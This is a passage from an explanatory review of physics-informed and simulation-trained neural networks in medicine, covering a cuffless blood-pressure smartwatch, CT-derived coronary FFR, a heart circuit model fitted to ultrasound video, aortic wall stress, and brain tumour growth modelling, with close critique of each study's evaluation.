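along with a similar momentum equation for the outward motion. Here $Du_z/Dt$ is the acceleration of a small parcel of blood as the flow carries it along, and the term with $\nabla^2 u_z$ is the friction between neighbouring layers of blood that move at different speeds. At the wall, the blood must have no forward speed and must move outwards as fast as the wall does. Because the wall's position depends on the pressure, the program estimates the position from the network's own output, corrects it five times, and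 enforces the conditions there. Further loss terms compare the network's pressure and velocity with reference values at the start of the heartbeat and at both ends of a short stretch of artery. The reference values come from the flow part of the forward model, which calculates them from the measured pressure.

None of these equations contains the resistance at the wrist. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include it, and they leave adding Maxwell's equations to the loss for later work. Training on real people therefore does not use the electrical part of the forward model, which explains why the watch should work, so the network has to learn the link between signal and pressure from labelled heartbeats.

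The equations do not determine the absolute pressure either, because the flow depends only on pressure differences and the wall equation only on the pressure's difference from a baseline. If one patient's pulse runs from 80 to 120 mmHg and another's has the same shape but runs from 100 to 140, the model has to learn the 20 mmHg difference from the labels.

### Three phases of training

Training starts with the encoder alone. Two temporary networks read its 47 numbers; one reconstructs the resistance signal and the other predicts the pressure curve. The loss gives the reconstruction a weight of 0.65 and the pressure 0.35, so the encoder learns a summary that preserves the signal and helps predict pressure. Crandall and colleagues then discard the temporary networks, freeze the encoder and train the flow network on the physics loss and the reference values, pairing random points in the artery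 with heartbeats from the training set. Finally they unfreeze the encoder and train both parts together on the same loss. Each of the last two phases can take more than 72 hours on either group of people. For the networks fitted to single individuals, they did only the joint training.

They first tested the architecture on simulated signals. They took 100,000 real pressure pulses from the PulseDB hospital collection and used the forward model to compute the resistance each would produce. The average systolic error was 0.6 mmHg, but simple linear regression also did well, and they concede that the task was oversimplified. When they varied seven properties at once, such as artery radius, wall stiffness and fat thickness, the error rose to 2.4 mmHg for systolic pressure and 3.3 for diastolic. In that test the network received each simulated person's values for those properties as extra inputs,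 which a watch would not have.

### Accuracy on familiar people

The healthy participants were 26 years old on average. Depending on their subgroup, they ran, cycled, gripped weights, strained against closed airways or put a hand in ice water, and the recordings include the resulting changes in blood pressure. The outpatients were 68 on average and sat still for a recording after a routine appointment. Thirty-two had hypertension, 22 had cardiovascular disease and 32 had other conditions. The labels came from finger devices that estimate pressure continuously, so they are less reliable than arterial-line readings.

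The table shows results for test heartbeats from people who were also in the training set. A shared network is fitted to the whole group, and a personal network to one individual. $r^2$ is the share of the variation in reference pressure that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. Errors are mean absolute errors in mmHg.

| People | Network | Systolic $r^2$ | Systolic error | Diastolic $r^2$ | Diastolic error |
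|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Shared | 0.428 | 8.59 | 0.448 | 6.67 |
| Healthy | Shared, with body measurements | 0.575 | 7.24 | 0.629 | 5.45 |
| Healthy | Personal | 0.626 | 6.62 | 0.680 | 4.99 |
| All outpatients | Shared | 0.774 | 7.26 | 0.807 | 3.89 |
| All outpatients | Personal | 0.860 | 6.25 | 0.895 | 3.30 |
| Hypertension | Shared | 0.752 | 8.25 | 0.854 | 4.30 |
| Cardiovascular disease | Shared | 0.859 | 6.67 | 0.811 | 3.30 |
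| Other conditions | Shared | 0.588 | 6.67 | 0.642 | 3.86 |

The results for the personal networks leave out 21 outpatients who had fewer than 100 training heartbeats, so the two rows for all outpatients cover slightly different groups of patients.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the weaker results in the healthy group to noisier signals and to the deliberate changes in pressure. Part of the difference comes from how $r^2$ is calculated. The shared network with body measurements was off by 7.2 mmHg on average in healthy people, and the outpatient network by 7.3 mmHg, yet their $r^2$ values are 0.575 and 0.774. Pressure varied more among the outpatients, so an error of the same size lowers $r^2$ less.

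The published standard deviations also can't be compared directly with the 8 mmHg limit for blood pressure devices, because they describe the spread of absolute errors and the limit applies to signed errors. The outpatients' systolic error, for example, is reported as 7.26 ± 8.46 mmHg. The limits of agreement in the supplement imply that the standard deviation of the signed systolic errors is 11.1 mmHg for the shared network and 8.5 mmHg for the personal ones, both above the limit. The diastolic figures, 6.1 and 4.4 mmHg, are within it.

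Crandall and colleagues recorded three intensive-care patients who had arterial lines, but considered this too few for the network to make predictions. The abstract nonetheless mentions successful tests in intensive care.

### What "calibration-free" covers

Crandall and colleagues fairly call the shared network calibration-free, since they do not adjust it to each user or give it the user's age, sex or weight. But except for ten people held out entirely, the training set included about 90% of each person's heartbeats, with their pressure labels. The network had hundreds of labelled heartbeats from most of the patients it was tested on, whereas an ordinary calibration uses a few cuff readings.

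They divided each recording into thirds, took one continuous block of about 3% of the recording from each third for testing, and made sure that no input overlapped between training and test. This is better than scattering heartbeats at random, but it is still a record-level split. An outpatient had roughly 400 usable heartbeats, or about five minutes of data, so a test block lasted around ten seconds and often had training data from the same sitting on both sides. Because the patient was at rest, a network that could identify the patient could already estimate the pressure quite well.

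The inputs make it easy to identify individual patients. Crandall and colleagues kept average resistance as an input because it improved the estimates, which they attribute to a link with average pressure. But their simulations suggest that average resistance depends mainly on artery radius and electrode position. Each outpatient had a single session, so average resistance could serve as a marker for that person wearing the watch in that place. It varied considerably between outpatients, with a standard deviation of 4 ohms.

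The body measurements in the healthy group raise the same problem. They include the depth and diameter of two arteries, measured by ultrasound, as well as wrist circumference and forearm length. Adding them raised the systolic $r^2$ from 0.428 to 0.575. Crandall and colleagues argue that anatomy helps the network interpret the signal, which is plausible given how strongly anatomy affects resistance. But the measurements are constant for each person and differ between people, so the network could also use them to identify the person. A test on people it was trained on can't separate the two effects. A user would also need an ultrasound examination before wearing the watch.

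Crandall and colleagues also made the test easier by removing the 5% of test heartbeats whose pressure curves fitted the patterns in the training data worst. This requires the reference pressure, which a person wearing the watch at home would not have.

In the supplement, Crandall and colleagues write that testing on people already seen in training is not data leakage in this study, because they did not intend a formal validation. However, the caption of the main clinical figure describes monitoring with "no cuff and no self-reported data for calibration", and only its last sentence mentions that the results exclude the unseen patients.

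### The ten unseen people

Crandall and colleagues held four healthy participants and six outpatients out of training. They picked the healthy participants at random within subgroups. To choose the outpatients, they fitted a linear model on everyone's data to predict pressure from resistance, ranked the outpatients by how well the model fitted them, and drew six at random from the better half. The held-out outpatients therefore had signals with a relatively simple relationship to their pressure, which should have made the test easier.

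The supplement reports most results for unseen and familiar people combined, with each group making up roughly half of the test data.

| Test data | Systolic $r^2$ | Systolic error | Diastolic $r^2$ | Diastolic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, familiar only | 0.575 | 7.24 | 0.629 | 5.45 |
| Healthy, with 4 unseen people | 0.357 | 9.12 | 0.397 | 7.39 |
| Outpatients, familiar only | 0.774 | 7.26 | 0.807 | 3.89 |
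| Outpatients, with 6 unseen patients | 0.328 | 11.82 | 0.502 | 6.42 |

Half of the data in the second and fourth rows comes from familiar people, so the errors on unseen people must be larger than those rows show. The outpatients' systolic pressure in the clinic averaged 128 mmHg with a standard deviation of 18. Guessing 128 for everybody would be wrong by roughly 14 mmHg on average, so the network may do little better than a constant guess on a new patient. The combined systolic errors, counted with their sign, had a spread of 17 mmHg, more than twice the device limit.

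Crandall and colleagues report individual errors only for the six outpatients, measured over the whole pressure curve. The median errors were 8.9, 9.1, 9.1, 13.5, 21.4 and 21.7 mmHg, compared with 4.8 mmHg for the typical familiar patient. Six patients are too few to estimate how often the network would fail, but all six had larger errors than the typical familiar patient, and two had errors more than four times as large. In the supplement, Crandall and colleagues conclude that the network "struggles with generalization for BP prediction on unseen subjects" and blame the small number of people in training. In the main text, they say only that the method needs further evaluation.

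Crandall and colleagues also compare their combined results favourably with an earlier bioimpedance study by Hsiao and colleagues, which left out one person at a time and had an average error of 10.6 mmHg over systolic and diastolic pressure together. Every test person in that study was new to the model, so the comparison favours the watch. Their criticism of how Hsiao and colleagues calculated $r^2$ is better founded. Pooling systolic and diastolic readings inflates the score, because even a poor model can predict that systolic pressure is higher. In Crandall and colleagues' own outpatient data, including unseen patients, pooling the two raises $r^2$ from 0.328 and 0.502 to 0.809.

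### Checking the velocities with ultrasound

The flow network also predicts how fast the blood moves. In the healthy group, Crandall and colleagues compared its predicted peak speed for each test heartbeat with a single Doppler ultrasound value per person, measured at the upper arm. The ultrasound value fell within the range of the network's predictions for 76% of participants, and within the middle half of the predictions for 38%. The overall distributions of measured and predicted speeds overlapped closely, and Crandall and colleagues call the agreement excellent.

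The test is weaker than that suggests. If a person's predictions had the same spread as the true speeds, about half of the ultrasound values should fall in the middle half of the predictions, but only 38% did. The distributions would also overlap if the network predicted typical speeds for everyone, regardless of whose flow was fast or slow. Crandall and colleagues took the ultrasound and watch recordings at different times, which they say rules out a direct correlation. They stress that the network never trained on measured velocities. It did train on velocities that the forward model had calculated from measured pressure, so the comparison largely tests the forward model. The network's speeds at the peak of the beat were about 3.4 cm/s lower on average than the forward model's.

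### What the flow equations added

Crandall and colleagues ran several simpler methods on the same data. Their personal networks did about as well as plain networks of similar size, but their shared networks did clearly better, and they suggest that the physics helps the network generalise. However, the plain networks lacked the trained encoder as well as the physics. A better comparison is with the encoder and its temporary pressure-predicting network from the first phase of training, which had no physics loss. Adding the flow equations slightly improved the results for the outpatients and slightly worsened them for the healthy group. Most of the gain in pressure accuracy therefore seems to come from the encoder.

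*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), which describes a competing device, also suggests that high accuracy may be possible without physical constraints. It reports a systolic error of 4.2 mmHg in healthy people, compared with 7.2 mmHg for the watch. The two studies used different people and sensors, so the comparison is loose.

The flow equations do provide a velocity at every point in the artery, which a plain network cannot. From this, Crandall and colleagues hope to estimate the friction of blood on the artery wall, which changes in hypertension and atherosclerosis. They also argue that their forward model gives bioimpedance a theory connecting the signal to pressure, which light-based sensors lack. Electrical current is less sensitive than light to skin colour and surroundings, and it reaches deeper tissue. Patients needed no gel or skin preparation, which makes the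 recordings closer to everyday use than those from wet or graphene electrodes. These are good reasons to study the sensor further, whichever network processes its signal.

They also argue that physical constraints let a network produce realistic pressure curves unlike any in its training data, so it needs fewer labels. That benefit should be largest for new patients. The results for the ten unseen people show no sign of it, though no score has been published for a network without physics on the same ten.

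### Further studies and access to the data

Crandall and colleagues call for a clinical study that follows an established validation protocol, at the bedside and at home. They also want to test people whose pressure changes when they stand up, and more people with uncontrolled hypertension, since 12 of their 32 hypertensive patients had normal pressure under treatment. Accuracy over time is unknown because everyone took part only once. To improve results on new patients, they propose recruiting more participants and two methods they had not yet tried, pretraining on simulated signals and using recordings without pressure labels. A further study with arterial-line readings was under way.

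B-Secur, a company in Belfast, helped fund the work, as did the US National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The senior researcher, Benjamin Sanchez, holds equity in B-Secur and advises it, and is chief scientific officer of another company, Hemodynamiq. The data are not public because the project had industry funding, and a patent covers the code. Researchers can request parts of the data and code, subject to licensing agreements. According to HospiMedica's *Cuffless wearable enables continuous blood pressure monitoring for hypertension care*, the University of Utah owns the intellectual property and is looking for ways to commercialise it.

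The University of Utah's *Wearable device can continuously monitor blood pressure without the pesky cuffs* (2026) reports that *Nature Communications* posted an unedited early version of the paper on 14 May 2026. That version's title no longer includes "calibration-free". No independent group appears to have tested the watch. The data and code are not open, so another team would have to build its own version or obtain a licence before testing it.

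## Heart and artery models trained on simulated data

The smartwatch team proposed pretraining on simulated signals to get better results on new patients. Cardiologists already have about a decade of experience with a similar idea. Engineers solve the equations of blood flow for thousands of invented arteries and train a network on the solutions. This puts the physics in the training data, one of the four places where a physical law can be included. The best-tested of these networks was trained on no real patients, so every patient in its tests was new to it.

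### The pressure beyond a narrowing

Fatty deposits can narrow the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. A cardiologist must then decide whether a narrowing reduces blood flow enough to justify opening the artery with a stent, a small mesh tube. The narrowing's appearance is not a reliable way to judge this, because one that halves an artery's width may or may not leave the muscle beyond it short of blood.

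Fractional flow reserve (FFR) measures the effect directly. The cardiologist threads a wire with a pressure sensor from the wrist or groin into the coronary artery and gives a drug that opens up the small vessels in the heart muscle. FFR is the average pressure beyond the narrowing, $P_d$, divided by the average pressure in the aorta, $P_a$, while the drug is working:

$$\text{FFR} = \frac{P_d}{P_a}.$$

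If the pressure is 100 mmHg in the aorta and 75 mmHg beyond the narrowing, FFR is 0.75. Doctors usually take a value of 0.80 or less to mean the narrowing restricts blood supply. Repeated measurements in the same artery differ slightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.018.

A simple circuit shows what this number depends on. The same blood flows first through the narrowing, with resistance $R_s$, and then through the small vessels, with resistance $R_m$. If the low pressure in the veins is ignored,

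$$\text{FFR} = \frac{R_m}{R_m + R_s}.$$

FFR is 0.80 when the narrowing has a quarter of the resistance of the small vessels. It depends as much on the small vessels as on the narrowing, and the small vessels are too fine to appear on a scan.

### Simulating the flow from a CT scan

A coronary CT angiogram is a CT scan taken after an injection of contrast dye, and it shows the inside of the arteries without a catheter. Reading it by eye gives only the degree of narrowing, but software can also use it to calculate FFR. The software first traces the edge of each artery (segmentation) to get a three-dimensional shape. It then assigns a pressure to the aorta and a resistance, lowered to imitate the drug, to the small vessels at the end of each branch. Finally, it solves the equations of fluid flow inside the shape.

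The method reached cardiac imaging in 2011 with the DISCOVER-FLOW trial, according to *Artificial Intelligence Advancements in the Cardiovascular Imaging of Coronary Atherosclerosis*. The American company HeartFlow sells a full three-dimensional simulation as a service, and hospitals send it their scans for analysis. Siemens developed a simplified version that treats the arteries as one-dimensional tubes and runs on a workstation in the hospital. Both apply the physics to the patient's own anatomy and need no training examples to solve the flow.

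### Twelve thousand invented arteries

Even the simplified Siemens simulation took about 196 seconds per patient, so engineers at the company trained a network to replace it. Training on measured FFR would require a catheter for every label. *Synthetic data-driven hemodynamic determination in medical imaging* (Comaniciu, Itu and colleagues, 2016), a Siemens patent, instead proposes changing a computer model of the arteries in many ways, calculating the flow for each version, and training on the results.

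The engineers generated 12,000 coronary trees this way. A program placed up to three narrowings on each main branch and up to two on each side branch, and varied their severity, length, position and taper. The simplified simulation calculated the FFR throughout each tree. The 87 real patients in the engineers' first clinical test provided 125 measured lesions. At that rate, 12,000 invasive measurements would have required more than 8,000 patients, and each measurement would have covered one point in one artery.

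The network's input is 28 numbers that describe the shape of the artery at one point and of the arteries upstream and downstream. Four hidden layers of 256, 64, 16 and 4 units lead to a single output, the FFR at that point. The network has about 25,000 weights, which is small by current standards. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the simulated FFR, with no physics loss. The calculation takes 2.4 seconds.

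*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment*, a 2026 review, says the synthetic database exposed the algorithm to a broader range of narrowings, vessel sizes and branching patterns. Models trained on small datasets can fail on patients outside the training range. The synthetic database addresses this problem because the engineers could choose its range, but only for properties they thought to vary.

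### Tests against the pressure wire

On the 87 patients, the network's FFR had a correlation of 0.9994 with the simulation's and differed from it by −0.0008 ± 0.0039. That spread is about a fifth of the variation between repeated invasive measurements. The network's correlation with the invasive FFR was only 0.729. Nearly all of its error therefore came from the simulation it copied and from the scan, so more synthetic arteries of the same kind could hardly have reduced that error.

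Wire measurements showed an FFR of 0.80 or less in 38 of the 125 lesions. The network identified 31 of these (a sensitivity of 81.6%) and correctly classified 73 of the other 87 as harmless (a specificity of 83.9%). Its overall accuracy was 83.2%, but calling every lesion harmless would have been right 70% of the time, so accuracy alone makes any method look better than it is in this group.

The largest early test was the MACHINE registry, which covered 351 patients and 525 vessels at five centres in Europe, Asia and the United States. Reading the CT scan by eye was correct for 58% of vessels (95% confidence interval 54% to 63%), and the network raised this to 78% (75% to 82%). Accuracy per patient rose from 71% to 85%. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The network cleared 62 of the 85 patients whom the scan alone had wrongly flagged.

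In 2018, Tesche, De Cecco and colleagues compared the network with the simulation in the same patients. Radiologists at one hospital tested the network on 105 patients with 117 lesions. The table gives the AUC for telling harmful narrowings from harmless ones.

| Test | Network | Simulation | Degree of narrowing on CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACHINE registry | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Tesche and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
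| Single hospital, 105 patients | 0.86 | not tested | 0.78 |

The network matched the simulation both times and outperformed the degree of narrowing in all three tests. These results are much stronger than those for blood pressure because the test patients were not in the training data, they came from several countries, and the reference was an invasive measurement.

In the single-hospital study, however, the network missed 14 of the 36 harmful narrowings, a sensitivity of 61%. The radiologists also tried a much simpler method that combined the degree of narrowing with a hand-scored estimate of how much heart muscle the artery supplies beyond the narrowing. Its AUC was 0.85, statistically indistinguishable from the network's. With only 36 harmful narrowings, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that a large part of the benefit comes from knowing how much muscle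 the narrowing affects.

All of these patients had undergone the invasive test, which doctors do not order for most people with chest pain. The single hospital also left out 51 of its 156 eligible patients, for reasons such as old stents, completely blocked arteries and blurred scans. The accuracy figures apply to the remaining patients.

### Where simulated arteries differ from real ones

The synthetic trees had exact edges, whereas in a real scan someone has to find them. For smooth flow in a narrow tube of length $L$ and radius $r$, the resistance is

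$$R_s = \frac{8\mu L}{\pi r^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the viscosity of blood. Suppose the true radius at the narrowing is 0.75 mm and the segmentation gives 0.70 mm. This error is about a tenth of the width of a typical CT pixel, but it raises the calculated resistance by 32%. If the true FFR was 0.80, the calculated FFR is 0.75. Real flow through a narrowing is more complicated than this formula, but the strong dependence on radius remains. Calcium makes the problem worse because it looks bright on CT and blurs the edge of the channel. In the single-hospital study, calcified arteries accounted for eight of the 21 wrong classifications, although the total amount of calcium did not significantly predict errors.

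Segmentation also takes up most of the time. Replacing the flow equations with a network made the flow calculation about 80 times faster in the engineers' own test. But in the comparison by Tesche and colleagues, processing a patient took 40.5 minutes with the network and 43.4 with the simulation, only 7% less, because people still had to check and correct the outlines.

The synthetic set also contained no aneurysms or rare malformations, and it lacked some complicated patterns in which narrowings follow one another or extend along much of an artery. Long or diffuse narrowings were the most common feature of the errors at the single hospital, appearing in 11 of 21.

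Simulated datasets can also rest on very few real people. Chi, Roychowdhury and colleagues used 252 simulated narrowings at artery branch points, all derived from the arteries of seven patients (*Simulation-based machine learning for real-time assessment of side-branch hemodynamics*). Varying the geometry adds shapes that none of the seven had, but the variation reflects the researchers' assumptions about how arteries differ. Data from seven patients provide little basis for checking those assumptions.

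Another source of error is the resistance of the small vessels. Suppose the software assumes a typical value and calculates an FFR of 0.80, but the patient's resistance is 50% higher. The circuit formula then gives a true FFR of 0.86, so the narrowing is less harmful than the software indicates. The network makes the same error because the simulation that labelled its training examples also assumed the typical value.

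*Incorporating clinical parameters to improve the accuracy of angiography-derived computed fractional flow* tested how much patient-specific small-vessel resistance matters when FFR is calculated from X-ray images instead of CT. With the same average resistance for every patient, accuracy was 73%. Using machine learning to estimate each patient's resistance from the size of the vessels and the amount of muscle they supply raised accuracy to 81%, and adding the heart's mass and wall thickness from ultrasound raised it to 89%. Using the average instead of the best patient-specific estimate therefore lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, which better flow equations would not have recovered.

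On simulated data, networks that include a simplified flow equation still predict pressure losses in coronary arteries better than purely data-driven ones, especially when there are few training examples. One such method reproduced the FFR from a full three-dimensional simulation with an error spread of 0.021, close to that of a repeated invasive measurement. But the method cannot remove the errors that the full simulation makes on real patients.

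### Trials and guidance

*Imaging‑Derived Coronary Fractional Flow Reserve* (Zhu, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods into physics-based, machine-learning and physics-informed. Most of the clinical evidence concerns HeartFlow's simulation.

Several early studies suggested that the simulation could spare patients an invasive angiogram. *Current Concepts and Future Applications of Non-Invasive Functional and Anatomical Evaluation* reports that, in one group of patients referred for the procedure after an abnormal heart scan, 53% could have avoided it. *Artificial Intelligence Based Multimodality Imaging* describes a study by Rabbat and colleagues of 431 patients who had a CT scan either alone or with simulated FFR. The simulation gave a conclusive result in more than 90% of cases, and no patient who put off the invasive angiogram had a major cardiac event. Neither finding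 comes from a randomised comparison, so differences between the patients could explain part of the benefit.

FORECAST, a later randomised trial at 11 British centres, assigned 1,400 people with chest pain either to usual care or to a CT scan, with simulated FFR if the scan showed a significant narrowing. After nine months, 19% of the FFR group had had an invasive angiogram, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Costs, symptoms and the rate of major cardiac events did not differ significantly. Many patients in the usual-care group also had a CT scan first, which made it harder to show a benefit from adding simulated FFR.

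The PRECISE trial, which HeartFlow funded, assigned 2,103 people in North America and Europe to usual testing or a new strategy. Under the new strategy, people at very low risk could postpone testing, and the others had a CT scan, with simulated FFR if necessary. Within a year, 10.2% of the usual-testing group had an invasive angiogram that found no serious narrowing, compared with 2.6% of the new-strategy group. In the same period, 1.1% of the usual-testing group and 1.7% of the new-strategy group died or had a non-fatal heart attack, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the FFR calculation and how much from the CT scan or the postponed tests.

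The best trial of a network is TARGET, in which six Chinese hospitals ran machine-learning software on site. All 1,216 patients already had a CT scan showing an intermediate narrowing, so the trial isolates the effect of the FFR calculation better than PRECISE does. With the software, 69% of patients went on to an invasive angiogram, against 79% with standard care. Among those who had an angiogram, 28% needed no treatment in the software group, against 46% with standard care. Slightly more patients overall received a stent or bypass in the software group, and major cardiac events over a year did not differ significantly.

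The Siemens network has less clinical evidence behind it. *Impact of machine-learning CT-derived fractional flow reserve* (2020) retrospectively applied on-site machine-learning FFR to patients from CRESCENT I and II, two randomised trials of heart CT. The results suggested that the software would have reduced further testing and changed some treatment decisions. This is an estimate of what doctors would have done, because the trials randomised patients to the CT scan, not to the software. In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence in Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography* described the Siemens approach as available only for research, while Keya Medical, a company in Beijing, was already selling a deep-learning product called DeepVessel FFR.

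Official guidance first covered the simulation. The FDA cleared HeartFlow's service in 2014, and in 2017 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended it for patients with recent chest pain who are having a coronary CT scan. Under the 2021 American chest pain guidelines, FFR from CT is reasonable when the scan shows a narrowing of 40% to 90%. The main change for patients is that fewer have a catheter procedure that finds nothing to treat. The trials have not shown that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks.

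### A heart as an electrical circuit

A calculated coronary FFR can be checked against a single invasive measurement. In *Med-Real2Sim*, Kuang, Dean and colleagues (2024) attempted the more ambitious task of estimating the pressures inside a patient's heart from an ultrasound video. Doctors can assess the heart's main pumping chamber, the left ventricle, by plotting its pressure against its volume over one heartbeat. The shape of this loop reveals problems that volume alone can miss, but drawing it requires a catheter in the heart because an ultrasound scan shows only the volumes.

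Their physical model is an electrical circuit in which voltage stands for pressure and current for blood flow. Resistors represent the resistance of vessels and valves, and capacitors the elastic storage of blood. Diodes, which pass current in only one direction, represent the valves. Engineers call this a lumped-parameter model because it treats each part of the circulation as a single component. The falling-pressure equation with its $R$ and $C$ is the smallest example. Kuang and colleagues used a version with four pressures and one flow.

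The beating of the heart enters through the elastance $E(t)$, the stiffness of the ventricle, which rises and falls with every beat. The pressure in the ventricle, $P$, follows from its volume $V$:

$$P(t) = E(t)\,\big(V(t) - V_d\big),$$

where $V_d$ is the theoretical volume at zero pressure. With a volume of 60 ml, a $V_d$ of 10 ml and an elastance of 2 mmHg per ml at the peak of the contraction, the pressure is 100 mmHg. The volume changes as blood enters through the mitral valve and leaves through the aortic valve:

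$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{\max(P_{LA} - P,\,0)}{R_M} - \frac{\max(P - P_{Ao},\,0)}{R_A}.$$

Here $P_{LA}$ is the pressure in the left atrium, the chamber that fills the ventricle, and $P_{Ao}$ is the pressure in the aorta. $R_M$ and $R_A$ are the resistances of the two valves. If the pressure in the atrium is 2 mmHg higher than in the ventricle and $R_M$ is 0.005 mmHg·s/ml, blood flows in at 400 ml per second. A diseased valve with ten times the resistance would let in 40 ml per second at the same pressures.

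The circuit has 14 independent constants. Kuang and colleagues let seven vary between patients, including the valve resistances, the highest and lowest elastance, and the length of the heartbeat. They fixed the other seven at textbook values.

### Training through a frozen simulator

Kuang and colleagues trained in two steps because no dataset pairs thousands of ultrasound videos with the true constants of each heart. With such a dataset, an ordinary network could learn to predict the constants.

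In the pretraining step, the researchers drew 3,840 sets of constants from realistic ranges, solved the circuit equations for each, and recorded the volume of the ventricle at its fullest and emptiest. They then trained a small network to predict the two volumes from the constants. Doctors routinely judge how well the heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the ventricle that leaves with each beat. On 1,000 new simulated hearts, the ejection fraction calculated from the network's predicted volumes was off by 2.3 percentage points on average.

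In the fine-tuning step, they froze this small network and attached a much larger one that takes in the ultrasound video and outputs the seven constants. The frozen network turned the constants into two volumes, which were compared with the volumes doctors had marked on the scan. The error passed back through the frozen network but adjusted only the larger one. The larger network could therefore reduce the error only by finding constants that produce more accurate volumes in the simulated circuit.

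Kuang and colleagues call this self-supervised learning, which usually means learning from unlabelled data. Their method needs no labels from invasive measurements, but fine-tuning does use two volumes per video as labels. They trained on 7,466 labelled videos from EchoNet, a collection from Stanford University Hospital, and tested on 1,276. From CAMUS, a smaller collection of 500 videos, they used 450 for training and 50 for validation and testing. They count 10,024 patients in EchoNet's 10,030 videos, so nearly every video comes from a different person, and splitting the videos puts almost no one in both the training and test sets.

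They compared their method with a similar network that had no simulator. On EchoNet, the mean absolute error in ejection fraction was 5.40 percentage points with the simulator and 5.62 without it. On CAMUS, it was 6.81 with the simulator and 6.58 without it. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so the simulator had no consistent effect on accuracy. If simulated training made up for a lack of labels, the benefit should have appeared on CAMUS, which had far fewer labels, but a test on at most 50 videos is too small to be conclusive. Both methods did worse on EchoNet than the 2020 network from the Stanford team that released the dataset, which had an error of about 4.1 points.

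Kuang and colleagues argue that the method is valuable because it produces the constants and the pressure–volume loop, which the plain network cannot. They also fitted a separate PINN to each of 50 simulated hearts, and even over the 20 best results the error in ejection fraction averaged 7.7 points. The method needed a network that covers the whole range of constants, because training on videos uses a different simulated heart each time.

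### Several hearts for one video

Many combinations of the seven constants produce the same two volumes. The volume at the end of the contraction is roughly $V_d + P/E_{\max}$, where $E_{\max}$ is the highest elastance. A heart with $V_d$ = 10 ml, $E_{\max}$ = 2.5 mmHg per ml and a pressure of 100 mmHg empties to 50 ml. So does a heart with the same $V_d$, an $E_{\max}$ of 3.5 mmHg per ml and a pressure of 140 mmHg. Both values of $E_{\max}$ are within the allowed range, but a doctor would treat these two patients very differently.

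In an appendix, Kuang and colleagues prove that the circuit's constants are unique. The proof requires complete curves of every pressure, volume and flow, but training used two volumes and no pressures. Kuang and colleagues also acknowledge that different states of the heart can look almost identical on a scan.

The textbook constants then largely determine the model's pressure estimate. The model fixes the resistance of the body's arteries at 1.0 mmHg·s/ml. If a heart pumps 70 ml every 0.8 seconds, the average pressure in the arteries comes out about 88 mmHg above that in the left atrium. In a patient whose arteries have a resistance of 1.5, the same flow would require about 131 mmHg, but the model cannot represent this patient. The model's heartbeat length, which also affects this calculation, can be wrong too, because the loss compares only volumes. Measuring blood pressure with an arm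 cuff and counting the pulse would supply much of the missing information.

Kuang and colleagues did test whether the loops contain information beyond the labels. They used doctors' diagnoses of mitral stenosis, a narrowing of the valve that fills the ventricle, which 263 EchoNet patients had and which were not used in training. The average simulated loop of 100 of these patients differed from that of 100 others in the direction that textbooks describe, although ejection fraction alone could not separate the groups. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between averages, and they don't report how many individual patients the loops would classify correctly. Mitral stenosis also leaves the ventricle less full, so the volumes the network learned to predict could account for part of the difference.

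Kuang and colleagues also added a simulated heart pump to each patient's circuit, which raised the average ejection fraction by 17.6% on CAMUS and 18.9% on EchoNet. Published studies of real pumps also find a rise, but no patient in either dataset was measured before and after receiving one. Kuang and colleagues state that they had no pressure or resistance measurements to compare with, and that fine-tuning for clinical use would require them. Med-Real2Sim can estimate volumes in unseen patients, but the accuracy of its pressure estimates is unknown.

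### Stress in the wall of the aorta

Aneurysms of the aorta raise the same difficulty, because the quantity of interest is one that nobody can measure in a living patient. When the first part of the aorta bulges, its wall can tear, often fatally. Surgeons decide whether to operate mainly by the diameter of the bulge, and this rule misses many patients whose aorta later tears. A tear occurs where the stress, the force per unit area inside the wall, exceeds the strength of the tissue. For a thin-walled tube with radius $r$, wall thickness $h$ and internal pressure $P$, the stress around the wall is

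$$\sigma = \frac{P\,r}{h}.$$

At a pressure of 120 mmHg (16 kPa), the wall stress in an aorta 50 mm across is 200 kPa if the wall is 2 mm thick and 267 kPa if it is 1.5 mm thick. Real aneurysms are irregular, so engineers use finite element analysis, which divides the wall into thousands of small pieces and finds the stresses that balance the forces on each.

Zhu, Abudupataer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks Meet Multimodal Large Language Models*, aim to make such predictions fast enough for real-time use. The surgeons, at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, trained a PINN on data from mechanical simulations to predict the stress in the aortic wall. A multimodal large language model, which can process images as well as text, then assesses the risk from the predicted stresses and a description of the aorta's shape.

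As with the coronary network, simulation supplies labels that would otherwise not exist, and a close match would show that the PINN reproduces the simulation well. The coronary network was also tested against pressure-wire measurements in hundreds of patients, and its correlation with those was 0.729, compared with 0.9994 for the simulation. For wall stress, the nearest equivalent test is to follow patients and record whose aorta tears. Calculated stresses depend heavily on assumed wall properties, which vary between patients and are hard to determine from a scan. A written assessment could make an uncertain stress estimate look more reliable than it is, unless it reports how much the result changes with the assumed thickness and stiffness.

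## Brain tumour growth fitted to one patient's scans

Doctors need to know how far a glioblastoma has spread, but they cannot measure this in a living patient. Glioblastoma is a common and very aggressive brain tumour, with a median survival of about 15 months. Surgeons remove the visible tumour soon after diagnosis, and radiotherapy and chemotherapy follow, but the tumour almost always grows back because its cells have already moved into the surrounding brain. Unkelbach, Menze and colleagues (2014), in *Radiotherapy planning for glioblastoma based on a tumor growth model*, explain that scans directly show only the part where tumour cells are dense. Brain tissue with few tumour cells looks normal.

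Radiotherapists therefore also treat a margin around the visible tumour. Current European guidelines recommend 15 mm around the tumour core, and a widely used American protocol adds 20 mm around the core and the swelling together. The margin is the same in every direction, but tumour cells move more easily through white matter, the brain's wiring, than through grey matter, and the fluid-filled spaces stop them. A uniform margin can therefore miss tumour cells in some places and irradiate healthy tissue in others, which can harm memory and thinking. A map of the tumour cells that scans don't show would let planners fit the treated area to each patient.

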